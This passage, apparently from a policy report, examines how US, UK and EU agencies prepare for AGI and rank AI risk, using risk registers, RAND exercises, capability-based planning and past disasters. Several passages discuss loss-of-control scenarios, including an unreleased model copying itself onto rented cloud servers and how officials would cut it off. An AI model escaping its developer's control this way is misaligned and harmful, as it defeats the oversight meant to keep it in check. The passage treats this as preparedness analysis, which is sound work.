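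The committee that Congress created to prepare for AGI expires on 31 December 2027. Demis Hassabis expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, and slower forecasts put it decades later, so the committee would close before AGI arrives under either forecast. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the law sets no tasks for the 11 months after the report, and they suggest that Congress use letters, hearings and briefings to keep the committee working.

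Senator Jim Banks of Indiana wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March 2026 and asked for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days. His letter, reproduced in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), shows how an agency's mandate can change the use of an estimate. Banks writes that many experts think AI may soon match or surpass people at various tasks, including AI research, and that the Pentagon should prepare for both rapid and slow progress. He then suggests six topics for the committee, all of which involve China, and treats the possibility that AI could rapidly improve itself as a question of whether one side could gain a lasting lead.

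### What the Pentagon does without being told

The Pentagon's leaders have put most of their effort into using AI faster. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting a system to do what its operators intend. The strategy also creates a "Barrier Removal Board" to remove whatever slows the department down. Three weeks earlier, in section 1513 of the defence act, Congress had told the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI against the benefits of better security. Hegseth decided in favour of speed before the department could have done much of that weighing.

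The Pentagon's safety work is on a slower schedule. Under section 1533 of the same act, a Pentagon team must develop a standard way to assess the department's AI models by June 2027, and the department must assess its major systems by January 2028. But a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so that they could adopt the most advanced models quickly. That deadline fell in early October, eight months before the assessment method is due. Kraus thinks the method may focus less on safety than the law suggests.

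Section 1533 also defines a "major" system as one with at least 500 users a year and leaves out systems used only for research and testing. Basumallik and colleagues think the most powerful systems might have few users, in which case the Pentagon would not have to assess them.

Around the start of October 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for drones and robots, led by a four-star officer, according to Financial Express' *What is Autowarcom?* This is consistent with Wilson's view of agencies. A new kind of weapon fits the armed forces' idea of their work, and they get a command to run it, whereas the response to a forecast of AGI is a committee without a budget. In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, but the office's mission stayed the same, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'*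 (2026).

Some members of Congress want to give that office a permanent role. With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026) lists proposals to make the office responsible for threats from AGI and to add China's progress towards AGI to the annual report on the Chinese military. Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) is a much more detailed proposal in the House. The office would define several levels of AGI, run exercises, write crisis plans and look for gaps in the Pentagon's legal powers. At least half of its technical staff working on AGI would need a graduate-level education in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience. This is close to the scenario planning that RAND's reviewers recommend, with a named office in charge and annual reports to Congress.

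The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its 2027 defence bill does not list AGI among the bill's AI measures. It does mention using AI agents "at scale and speed", security standards for those agents and a legal review process for autonomous weapons. The summary may omit smaller provisions, so it is only weak evidence of the committee's priorities.

### The Commerce Department's testing centre

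CAISI's mandate fits the civilian side of the problem much better. Its staff test AI models before release for abilities such as hacking and helping with weapons. But they depend on companies' voluntary cooperation and cannot stop a release.

The centre's troubles in 2026 had little to do with the quality of its forecasts or tests. In April its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, had been in the job only days when the White House asked him to resign. In May the White House told the centre to take down an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. In June several officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. These details come from unnamed people quoted in a *Wall Street Journal* report, which Hindustan Times carried as *White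 House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

Chris Fall, the next director, left after three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. Arvind Raman took over as acting director while still running the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices.

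Much of this fits Allison's account. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted model evaluations to give more weight to security. Other officials complained that the executive order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing by anyone would slow the industry. OpenAI wanted the centre to have more money and responsibility.

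Krasner's objection is also strong here. An agency following its own interests would be unlikely to stop publishing the work that made its reputation, and CAISI stopped because the White House told it to. A small civilian office's mandate gives it very little protection against people who work for the president.

Some of the secrecy may be justified, because a report that describes exactly how a model breaks into computers could help attackers. But Congress and outside researchers also used the published assessments to learn what the models could do, and in August members of Congress began asking why publication had stopped. The centre still tests models and works with other agencies, so the government still has the information. However, it is now much harder for anyone outside the government to tell whether officials are acting on it.

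Moving the work towards the security agencies could change which harms officials count. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others told the same reporter that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be true, so the centre's *b* could shrink even as its budget grew.

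### Export controls, investment and infrastructure

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of advanced chips and other sensitive technology, is in the Commerce Department alongside CAISI, but an early date for AGI has different implications for its work. If AGI is five years away, the chips that Chinese companies buy today could help to build it, which strengthens the case for refusing an export licence. The same forecast gives the bureau no obvious reason to worry about a dangerous model that never leaves the United States.

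The president can also overrule that logic. Kraus describes the Trump administration's efforts to approve sales of high-performance AI chips to China as a notable exception to its general policy of separating the two countries' technology. Officials who expect transformative AI soon could support either allowing or blocking these sales, since some think sales keep China dependent on American suppliers.

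Funding also differs by mandate. The 2026 defence act authorises $150 million a year for two years so that the Treasury can restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and other sensitive technology. Kraus calculates that this is about nine times what the Treasury asked for in 2024 to set up such a programme. It is 15 times the $10 million a year that CAISI receives. Congress has to appropriate authorised money before anyone can spend it, so the real difference may be smaller, but legislators find it easier to pay for protection against China than for tests of American models.

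The Department of Homeland Security sees AI mainly as a danger to power grids, hospitals and other infrastructure. It advises the owners, most of them private, and relies heavily on what they choose to tell it. The law that let companies and the government voluntarily share information about cyberthreats expired on 30 January 2026. Renewing it would be useful under any AGI timeline, and Congress was considering doing so in April, when the Congressional Research Service published *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

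The Energy Department has the national laboratories, with their scientists and supercomputers, and long experience protecting nuclear secrets. Harrigan's amendment would have the Pentagon consider copying Energy's rules for nuclear information to keep the most dangerous AI systems from spreading. The comparison is imperfect because the government itself produced most nuclear secrets, while private companies build the leading AI models and sell access to them. Neither Energy nor Homeland Security has a duty comparable to the one in section 1535, so their officials can ignore an AGI forecast without missing a deadline.

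### How economic forecasters treat AI

Budget forecasters have a mandate to project growth, tax revenue and spending. They have begun to include AI in those projections, usually as a modest addition to productivity growth. They have respectable reasons for keeping the addition modest, such as how slowly electricity raised productivity.

The form of a budget projection also hides unlikely events, even large ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the economy will grow by 2 per cent a year without AGI and by 10 per cent with it, and that AGI has a one-in-five chance of arriving in the period. The middle forecast is 2 per cent, exactly what it would be if AGI were impossible. The average is

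0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 per cent

but growth of 3.6 per cent would not happen in either case. The Congressional Budget Office aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes. That is sensible for a budget, but a finance minister who reads only the central line could easily believe that the economists had considered AGI and dismissed it.

A growth projection also fails to capture most of the losses. An AI-assisted epidemic would appear in it only as lower output, and output might rise while people lost their jobs to machines. The economists would be doing their job properly and would still give no warning of either. Adding a separate AGI scenario to the central projection would solve part of this problem without requiring them to agree on when AGI would arrive. For instance, they could show how tax revenue would change if wages fell while profits rose, since the United States taxes the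 two differently.

### Money in Britain, power in Brussels

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISSI's budget, so it can hire more specialists and run more tests. But it cannot stop a release either, so its influence depends on persuading the company or a minister.

The British government narrowed the AI Safety Institute's mandate when it renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It removed bias and freedom of speech from the institute's work and focused it on crime and national security. Since the start of Trump's second term, the American centre has changed its name twice and the Pentagon's AI office has changed its name once, but the Pentagon office's duties stayed the same.

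The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents from a company and test the model itself. The European Commission, which the office is part of, can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model and can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

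The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which covers serious harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This gives the AI Office a much broader *b* than the Pentagon's. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. Officials can measure this without a forecast, but computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and a model trained with less of it could turn out to be more harmful.

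The AI Office's mandate also has gaps. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, and it generally does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the rules. Enforcement began only a few months ago, so it is too early to say whether the Office will use its powers well.

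In terms of the rule, Britain has mostly reduced *c* by setting aside money for UK AISI's testing. The EU has given one office a broad *b* and the power to act on it. The United States has done neither for CAISI. Britain's approach is probably better for discovering a danger, and the EU's for making a company respond to one, so a government that wanted to do both would want a well-funded tester and a regulator required to respond to its findings.

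### Risks with several owners, and risks with none

The table lists who has a duty in the US federal government. It leaves out general criminal and consumer law, which also applies to AI companies.

| Part of the risk | Bodies with a duty | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| China's progress in AI | Pentagon, intelligence agencies, export-control bureau, Treasury | No single estimate that all of them must use |
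| AI-assisted hacking | National Cyber Director, National Security Agency, Homeland Security, CAISSI | Overlapping roles |
| The armed forces' own AI | Pentagon | Assessments exclude research systems and those with few users |
| Dangerous abilities in commercial models | CAISSI, with security officials claiming a larger part | CAISSI cannot stop a release |
| When AGI will arrive | Pentagon committee | Military focus, and it expires in December 2027 |
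| A company losing control of a model it has not released | None specifically | The president's science advisers are only studying the subject |

Making several agencies responsible for AI can help, because one may notice a Chinese breakthrough that another misses. But the agencies have to share what they know, which the CIA and FBI failed to do adequately before 11 September 2001. They also have to agree on who leads, which can take a long time, as it has in the argument over who evaluates American models.

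The last row is the most worrying. If companies keep their best systems in-house, as many researchers expect, the first model to do something seriously dangerous could be an unreleased one. CAISI would see it only if the company agreed, and the Pentagon's committee would have no clear reason to examine it. The EU's rules might not apply either, because the company would not have put the model on the market.

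The Associated Press reports that Trump asked AI companies in September to police themselves, but his administration has not said how it will check that they do. Outside evaluators cannot fully replace government checks, because the companies can limit the evaluators' access or stop using them.

Krasner would point out that the president could quickly assign this risk to somebody. The White House task force is the obvious candidate, since its leaders report directly to Trump and his chief of staff (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). When Trump created it, Senator Mark Warner welcomed the choice of leader but said nobody yet knew what authority the job carried, or whether it included reviewing the most advanced models (quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*). Without that authority, the task force could conclude that an unreleased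 model was dangerous and still have to ask the company what it planned to do about it.

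## How governments rank AI against other risks

Even an office with full authority over unreleased AI models would have to compete for money with work on floods, pandemics and hostile states. A danger's *risk priority* is the rank an agency or leader gives it among other dangers. Some governments work out part of this ranking in a national risk register, an official list of the dangers they plan for. Britain's is the easiest to study because the government publishes its method.

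### How Britain's register works

The British government assesses the most serious dangers to the country in a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment, and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. The July 2026 edition has 95 entries. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) and *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) describe how an entry gets its place:

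1. Officials consult experts about which risks to include, and one government department takes charge of each.
2. The department writes a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst plausible version of the event after leaving out highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic, up to half the population falls ill.
3. It estimates how likely that scenario is within a fixed period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two years for malicious acts such as cyberattacks, because those threats change faster.
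4. It scores the impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic), looking at seven kinds of harm that range from human welfare to international order. The most severe consequences drive the score.
5. Panels of outside experts challenge the result, and the government plots the risk on a grid of likelihood against impact.

| Likelihood score | Chance within the period |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
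| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. Each middle band covers a fivefold range of probability, so a department's estimate can be well off and still give the right score.

The grid covers only *acute* risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response, such as a fire or a terrorist attack. The government separately assesses *chronic* risks, which cause harm gradually over many years.

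### Where AI appears

The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, lists AI as one of 26 chronic risks, alongside climate change and plant pests. Officials thought the usual estimates of probability and impact worked less well for such risks, so they used scenarios, workshops and maps of how one risk makes another worse. The four pages on AI cover biased decisions, lost jobs, disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks and the possible design of biological weapons. They mention that AI could advance faster than safety measures, but they don't mention AGI or a model that escapes human control.

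AI also enters the risk grid indirectly. A department in charge of an acute risk must show how chronic risks such as AI add to it, and AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier for less skilled attackers. The register therefore has an obvious place for an AI-assisted attack on the water supply, which counts as a cyberattack, but not for a model that acts against its developer's wishes.

In February 2026 the minister Dan Jarvis was asked in Parliament whether the next edition of the register would include loss-of-control scenarios. He replied in the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. He also pointed to the science department's separate AI risk register, which covers AI's effects on security, defence, the economy and society. When the new edition came out in July, the guide still classed AI as a chronic risk. The additions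 it describes include failures of data infrastructure and interference in democracy, but not loss of control.

Asked whether the government had assessed the risk from superintelligent AI, the minister Baroness Lloyd answered in November 2025 that its development "must be taken seriously" (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). She also described considerable debate and uncertainty about it, which helps explain why the risk is so hard to place on a risk matrix.

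### What score would an AI catastrophe get?

Suppose officials tried anyway. They would need a five-year probability, and published estimates would give them very different ones.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave about a 2 per cent chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The AI experts' figure was 12 per cent. Spreading those chances evenly over the 78 years gives

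- superforecasters: 2.13 × 5 ÷ 78 = 0.14 per cent
- AI experts: 12 × 5 ÷ 78 = 0.8 per cent

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, already uses a five-year period, so its estimates need no conversion. The experts divided AI risk into 24 areas and, in 18 of them, put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10 per cent or more if current trends continued.

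| Estimate | Rough five-year chance | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.14% | 1 |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.8% | 2 |
| Expert study, 2026 | At least 10% | 4 or 5 |

These groups were predicting different events. In the 2026 study, a loss of more than $100 billion counts as catastrophic, which is far less severe than the death of a tenth of humanity. Spreading the risk evenly over 78 years is also crude, and the register covers harm to Britain, while these estimates cover the world. Still, an official who had to enter a likelihood score could defend either a 1 or a 4, and a 4 might rank AI alongside a pandemic.

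The other steps are also hard to apply to AI. Engineers can use records of past floods to decide which flood is a plausible worst case and which is too extreme to plan for, but no AI catastrophe has happened, so there is no comparable record for AI. The two time periods are also a problem, because risks from the same model could fall under either one. Criminal misuse of a model is a malicious threat, assessed over two years, but if the model escapes by itself, officials might call that an accident and assess it over five.

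There is a reasonable case for leaving AI off the risk grid, since an invented probability would look as reliable as the one for flooding. But "chronic" describes slow damage, and some of the AI dangers that most worry experts would be sudden. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that classifying AI as chronic leaves Britain with only one working way to prepare for an acute AI crisis, an internal review of the government's emergency capabilities.

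### The House of Lords' criticism

*Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee report, had already found faults in the method that apply to much more than AI. The committee concluded that the process gave too little weight to unlikely risks with severe effects, and that it failed to account for risks that develop slowly or for one failure setting off another. Ranking by likelihood and impact could also create false confidence. Pandemic influenza had been near the top of the register for years, and Britain was still unprepared for COVID-19. The committee wanted the government to build general resilience instead of forecasting and planning for each risk separately.

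The bias can arise because the impact scale stops at 5, so a disaster that kills a hundred thousand people and one that kills nearly everyone get the same score. If the second is less likely, it will rank lower on the grid, even though the rule *p* × *r* × *L* > *C* might justify spending far more on it.

In its reply, the government promised to renew its biosecurity strategy and update its resilience guidance (Cambridge Centre for Smart Infrastructure and Construction, *Government responds select committee report considering risk assessment and risk planning*). When the Lords debated the report in January 2023, the minister called it "of the highest quality" (Hansard, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*, 2023).

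Larger changes took longer. The assessment used to cover the next two years, and now covers the next five for non-malicious risks. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* came out three and a half years after the committee reported. Officials also now prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, such as the loss of essential services, which is close to what the committee asked for. But the assessment still uses the grid. The Cabinet Office is reviewing the method to let an entry include several scenarios, and will apply the results from 2027, at least five years after the criticism. A second Lords committee, appointed in January 2026, was due to report on national resilience by 30 November, according to Hazards Forum (2026).

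### The American and Chinese equivalents

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which Congress passed as part of a defence authorisation act, required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess threats that could seriously set back or end civilisation. It also required them to obtain expert estimates for the next 30 years. The law lists pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, severe climate change and threats from emerging technologies.

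RAND carried out the assessment and published it in October 2024, with AI as the emerging technology. It concluded that global catastrophic risk had been increasing and would probably continue to increase over the next decade. It found that AI was a danger in itself and could also worsen other dangers, for instance by helping someone design a pathogen or by destabilizing nuclear deterrence. RAND stressed how uncertain these findings were, and gave no firm probability of an AI catastrophe that officials could compare with the odds of an asteroid strike.

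AI is now an *assessed risk* in the United States, meaning that an official body has recorded a judgement of it. The 30-year horizon suits AI better than Britain's five-year one, but the law requires a new assessment only every ten years, which is too infrequent for AI. The next would arrive in the early 2030s, around when Metaculus users expect AGI.

China's leadership issued a revised national emergency plan in February 2025. According to Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, it lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. The plan therefore treats AI as a possible emergency, which Britain's register does not. But plans of this kind sort emergencies by type and severity so that officials know who should respond. This one gives no likelihoods, so it does not show whether the Chinese government considers AI more dangerous than earthquakes. Its practical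 effect on AI will depend on the detailed plans that ministries and provinces write under it.

### What RAND's "Infinite Potential" exercises found

Officials have months to rank risks for a register, but RAND has also watched people rank them under pressure. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which participants acted as senior advisers to the president. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor, staff presented options, and the participants had to recommend what the president should do. RAND's summary doesn't give the participants' real jobs.

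In the first of the scenario's two turns, American intelligence reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company announced that it had crossed a performance threshold that it said amounted to AGI, and asked for direct government support.

Participants first had to decide whether to believe these claims. China's 12-month schedule depended on technical assumptions that they could not easily check, and the company obviously stood to gain if its own claim was believed. Participants wanted the government to be able to judge such claims quickly and to know whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Many favoured more investment and looser energy rules for American companies, and some suggested giving them access to sensitive or even classified data.

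People who thought that falling behind China was worse than any threat to humanity recommended speeding up American AI work or obstructing China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

Participants' recommendations also depended on how long they thought the government had to act, which in turn depended on what each of them meant by AGI. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by cutting short its normal procedures.

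The people who worry most about China want to act against it, which is not very surprising. They may also have chosen a policy first and then come to hold a fear that fits it. The result about time and definitions is more useful because it identifies something that officials could settle before a crisis.

The exercise cannot show how likely the scenario is, or what a real president would do under pressure from donors, allies and Congress. Its opening may also have influenced the results. Participants heard first about a Chinese programme, and more of them might have prioritised safety if the scenario had begun with a model escaping from an American laboratory. RAND could test this by running both versions with similar groups. The exercise is better evidence of what advisers would lack, which clearly included a way to verify a company's claim to have built AGI.

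### Is losing the lead worse than losing control?

Both rankings have serious arguments behind them.

People who prioritise keeping America's lead in AI think that AGI could give its first owner a permanent military and economic advantage. They argue that if America slowed down alone, Chinese laboratories would carry on, leaving a less accountable government to manage the same technical danger. They also argue that a country well ahead has time to stop and test, while one a month behind probably doesn't. American intelligence agencies lean towards this view. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, reads their latest report as treating AI, quantum computing and advanced chips as the main components of national power.

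The argument is weakest on whether the advantage would last. America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years, and software is easier to steal than a bomb. The usual reply is that AI might help to improve itself, so a small lead would grow. That depends on a fast take-off, and experts disagree about whether one would happen.

The argument for putting loss of control or misuse first is that an engineered pathogen or a model nobody can shut down would harm Americans whichever country had trained the model, and the harm might be permanent. Racing makes this more likely because testing takes time that competitors don't want to spend. China would suffer too, so the two governments have something to negotiate about. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts thought practical safety measures would reduce the severity of harm, but they still put the chance of catastrophe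 above 10 per cent for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks.

The evidence here is weak because nothing on this scale has happened, and the estimates in the table above differ by a factor of at least 70. The remedy is also weak, because an understanding with Beijing would need a way for each side to check what is running in the other's data centres. Without one, the more honest side would fall behind.

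A calculation with invented figures shows where the two camps part. Suppose that racing cuts the chance of China reaching AGI first from 40 to 25 per cent, but raises the chance of a loss-of-control disaster from 5 to 8 per cent. Ignoring other effects, racing is worthwhile if

0.15 × *L*(China first) > 0.03 × *L*(control lost)

or in other words if losing control would be less than five times as bad as losing the race. An adviser who thinks it would be twice as bad should want to race, and one who thinks it would be fifty times as bad should not. They could agree on every probability and still give the president opposite advice.

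Some measures are worth having under either ranking. Protecting models from theft keeps them from both China and criminals. The government could use independent testing to learn whether a company really had AGI and whether the system was safe.

### Preparing functions instead of ranking scenarios

Mengesha and colleagues propose starting from those common measures. Their approach, *capability-based planning*, comes from defence and homeland security. Planners take a wide range of scenarios, work out what the government would need to be able to do in each, and look for abilities that many of the scenarios require.

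The choice of scenarios can still distort the result. An American list of emergency capabilities from the 2000s favoured those for dealing with terrorism, because 12 of the 15 scenarios behind it involved terrorism. To avoid a similar bias, the team used four kinds of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attack and AI-assisted cyberattack. For each kind, they varied three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations.

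A capability in this system is an action applied to a target, such as "contain" applied to "computing power". Raters ask five questions about each capability in each scenario. Take an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers, an example that Mengesha and colleagues mention, and the capability of cutting those computers off. These answers are only illustrative:

| Question | Plausible answer |
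|---|---|
| Does the scenario call for it? | Yes, once the copy is running |
| Could a competent government improvise it in time? | Probably not |
| Would the response fail without it? | Yes, unless the cloud company acts voluntarily |
| How much would it change the outcome? | A great deal with one cloud company, much less if the copy has spread to several |
| What harm would it do to others? | Possibly serious, if hospitals or banks use the same machines |

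A government probably could not shut down an AI model that had escaped onto commercial cloud servers, so planning starts with what it would need to do so. It would need an office in charge, the legal power to order the shutdown, a contact at each cloud company who can be reached at night, and a way to tell the model's activity from that of other customers. The United States does not even have an office in charge of responding if the model is unreleased. Officials can identify such gaps without agreeing whether the chance of an escape is 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent.

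Early warning also matters a lot in this example, because if the developer kept quiet for a week, the copy might spread beyond the reach of any one cloud company or country. California has required large developers to report certain serious incidents since January 2026, but a report doesn't give its recipient the power to switch anything off.

The team's pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and team members gave the ratings themselves. They judged that all but one of the 13 would generally need preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, so a government with 11 might fail almost as badly as one with none. Improvising looked easier in biological and cyber crises, because existing institutions could do part of the work. The team members acknowledge that these are a small group's first impressions, and a different team might have chosen other scenarios and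 found other gaps.

Some ranking remains. Giving every scenario equal weight is a judgement about what matters, and the order of capabilities can change with the goal. Coordination within government came near the top under most of the rules the team tried, but when they counted only actions that could decisively change the course of a crisis, it qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing models already in use. A finance ministry would still have to choose between AI and flood defences, which requires some idea of *p*.

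The least expensive recommendations avoid most of this difficulty. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments name a lead institution for each kind of crisis now, and check which AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators that institution could call on. Britain could do this within its existing review of 23 emergency capabilities, although no department is yet responsible for working out what an AI crisis would require.

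People who rank losing the lead in AI as the top risk may get less from the exercise. None of the 13 capabilities proved indispensable in the library's "Winning the AGI Race" scenario. The team suggests that the list may be missing a capability, or that winning a race is not a problem for emergency responders.

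## Four disasters that officials had assessed in advance

Nobody can yet check whether a government has prepared well enough for an AI emergency, but investigators have assessed governments' preparations for the attacks of 11 September 2001, the financial crisis of 2008, the Fukushima nuclear accident and COVID-19. In each case, officials or a company they regulated had documented the danger, or a similar one, beforehand.

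### The attacks of 11 September 2001

In 2001, al-Qaeda, the Islamist network led by Osama bin Laden, killed nearly 3,000 people with four hijacked airliners. In a July 1995 estimate, American intelligence agencies had predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States and listed Wall Street, the White House, the Capitol and civil aviation as vulnerable. Their six-page update in 1997 had three sentences on bin Laden and did not mention al-Qaeda, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), a chapter of its final report. The agencies completed no other national estimate of terrorism before the attacks.

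The warnings of 2001 were far more urgent. *The System Was Blinking Red*, another chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, follows them almost day by day. On 28 June Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, told National Security Advisor Condoleezza Rice that a major attack or series of attacks was "likely in July". But most of the reports pointed overseas, and few gave a time, place or method. On 27 July Clarke told Rice that the surge in warnings had stopped, although one report suggested that al-Qaeda had only postponed its plans by a few months. July ended without an attack, so anyone scoring forecasts then would have marked Clarke's as wrong.

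President George W. Bush had asked several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. CIA analysts answered on 6 August with an article in his daily briefing, "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in US". It was the 36th item that year on bin Laden or al-Qaeda, and the first about a possible attack in the United States. The analysts mentioned suspicious activity consistent with preparations for hijackings, but gave no probability or options. They also wrote that the FBI was running about 70 related investigations, which Bush told the commission he had found heartening. The Attorney General and the head of the FBI received a less sensitive briefing that did not mention possible hijackings or the FBI investigations. Clarke's group of agency representatives did not meet to discuss the warning.

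The government had divided responsibility largely by geography. The CIA watched terrorists abroad, the FBI investigated them at home, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set security rules for airlines and airports. Overseas, officials worked with about 20 countries to disrupt al-Qaeda cells, closed the embassy in Yemen and moved warships out of port in Bahrain.

They did very little at home. On 5 July Clarke and the CIA briefed the FAA, the immigration service and other domestic agencies, but the attendees understood they could not send warnings to their field staff, and nobody asked what they planned to do. Rice and her deputy did not think coordinating domestic agencies was their job. The commissioners concluded that "no one was looking for a foreign threat to domestic targets".

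The FAA had the clearest power to act, because it could order new security measures. Congress had also told it to promote the airline industry. According to JURIST's *Declassified report on aviation security* (2005), the FAA had at least 52 warnings and pieces of intelligence about al-Qaeda between April and 11 September, but none was specific enough to call for particular precautions. FAA analysts had listed a suicide hijacking among their scenarios in August 1999. They judged it unlikely because hijackers who meant to die could not bargain for the release of prisoners.

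The 9/11 Commission's *Counterterrorism Evolves* describes how weak the defences were. The FAA's no-fly list had 12 names, while a State Department watchlist had some 60,000. The 33 federal air marshals guarded domestic flights only when travelling to or from international ones. The FAA issued a few security directives in the summer of 2001, but none strengthened security at checkpoints or on board.

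Officials were also slow to act on two specific leads, each about a future hijacker. The CIA knew in January 2000 that a suspect named Khalid al-Mihdhar had a US visa, and learned that March that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Neither man was on the watchlist until 24 August 2001. Four days later the FBI's New York office received a request to find Mihdhar. The request was labelled "Routine", which allowed 30 days, and it went to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead.

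Immigration officers working with the FBI arrested Zacarias Moussaoui in Minnesota in mid-August. He knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. The head of the CIA heard about the case a week later, but the acting head of the FBI, whose agents had opened it, did not hear until 11 September.

Many FBI witnesses suggested that even if agents had found Mihdhar and Hazmi, they could only have followed the two men onto the planes. The 9/11 Commission disagreed. It thought that the government could have held both men on immigration grounds or as witnesses to an earlier bombing, and that this might have derailed the plot.

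The commissioners were less hopeful about other remedies. They thought watchlisting alone would probably not have stopped the attacks, because al-Qaeda adapted when some of its operatives could not enter the country. Clarke admitted that his policy advice would not have prevented the attacks even if the new administration had adopted it immediately. The 9/11 Commission lists hardened cockpit doors among the improvements, but they would have made little difference while airlines still trained crews to cooperate with hijackers.

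### Derivatives and the financial crisis of 2008

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a borrower's ability to repay a loan. By the late 1990s banks were trading enormous numbers of them privately ("over the counter") instead of on an exchange, so outsiders could not see who owed what to whom. Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), thought this was dangerous.

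On 7 May 1998 the CFTC published a "concept release", which asked the public whether its existing rules still suited the market. *Lessons Learned?*, a case study of the episode, puts the market's notional value, the figure used to calculate payments, at $29 trillion. The amount traders could actually lose was much smaller. In the release, Born did not give a date or a probability for a crisis, and she did not propose a rule.

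Other regulators objected even to the questions. A month earlier she had met Federal Reserve Chairman Alan Greenspan, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin and Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). All three opposed tighter regulation to some degree, according to a press report republished by IATP, a policy institute. According to notes of the meeting in POGO's *How Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, Greenspan said that the law contained contradictions, but that regulators should not "undercut the system that we are beholden to serve".

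According to Public Citizen's *Unregulated Derivatives Trading*, Lawrence Summers, then a senior Treasury official, called Born to say that 13 bankers in his office expected her to cause the worst financial crisis since the Second World War. On the day of the release, Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt jointly announced "grave concerns" and questioned whether the CFTC had jurisdiction.

Their objection had some merit. American law generally required futures contracts to trade on an exchange. If the CFTC decided that private derivatives were futures, courts might refuse to enforce contracts that banks had already signed.

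That September, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with derivatives of more than $1 trillion in notional value, nearly collapsed. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York persuaded 14 financial firms to put about $3.6 billion into the fund. Congress nevertheless barred the CFTC from making new rules on these derivatives for six months. Born, whose agency had tried to act on the risk, left in 1999, and in December 2000 Congress exempted most over-the-counter derivatives from the CFTC's oversight. The notional value of over-the-counter derivatives worldwide grew from about $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to $673 trillion in June 2008.

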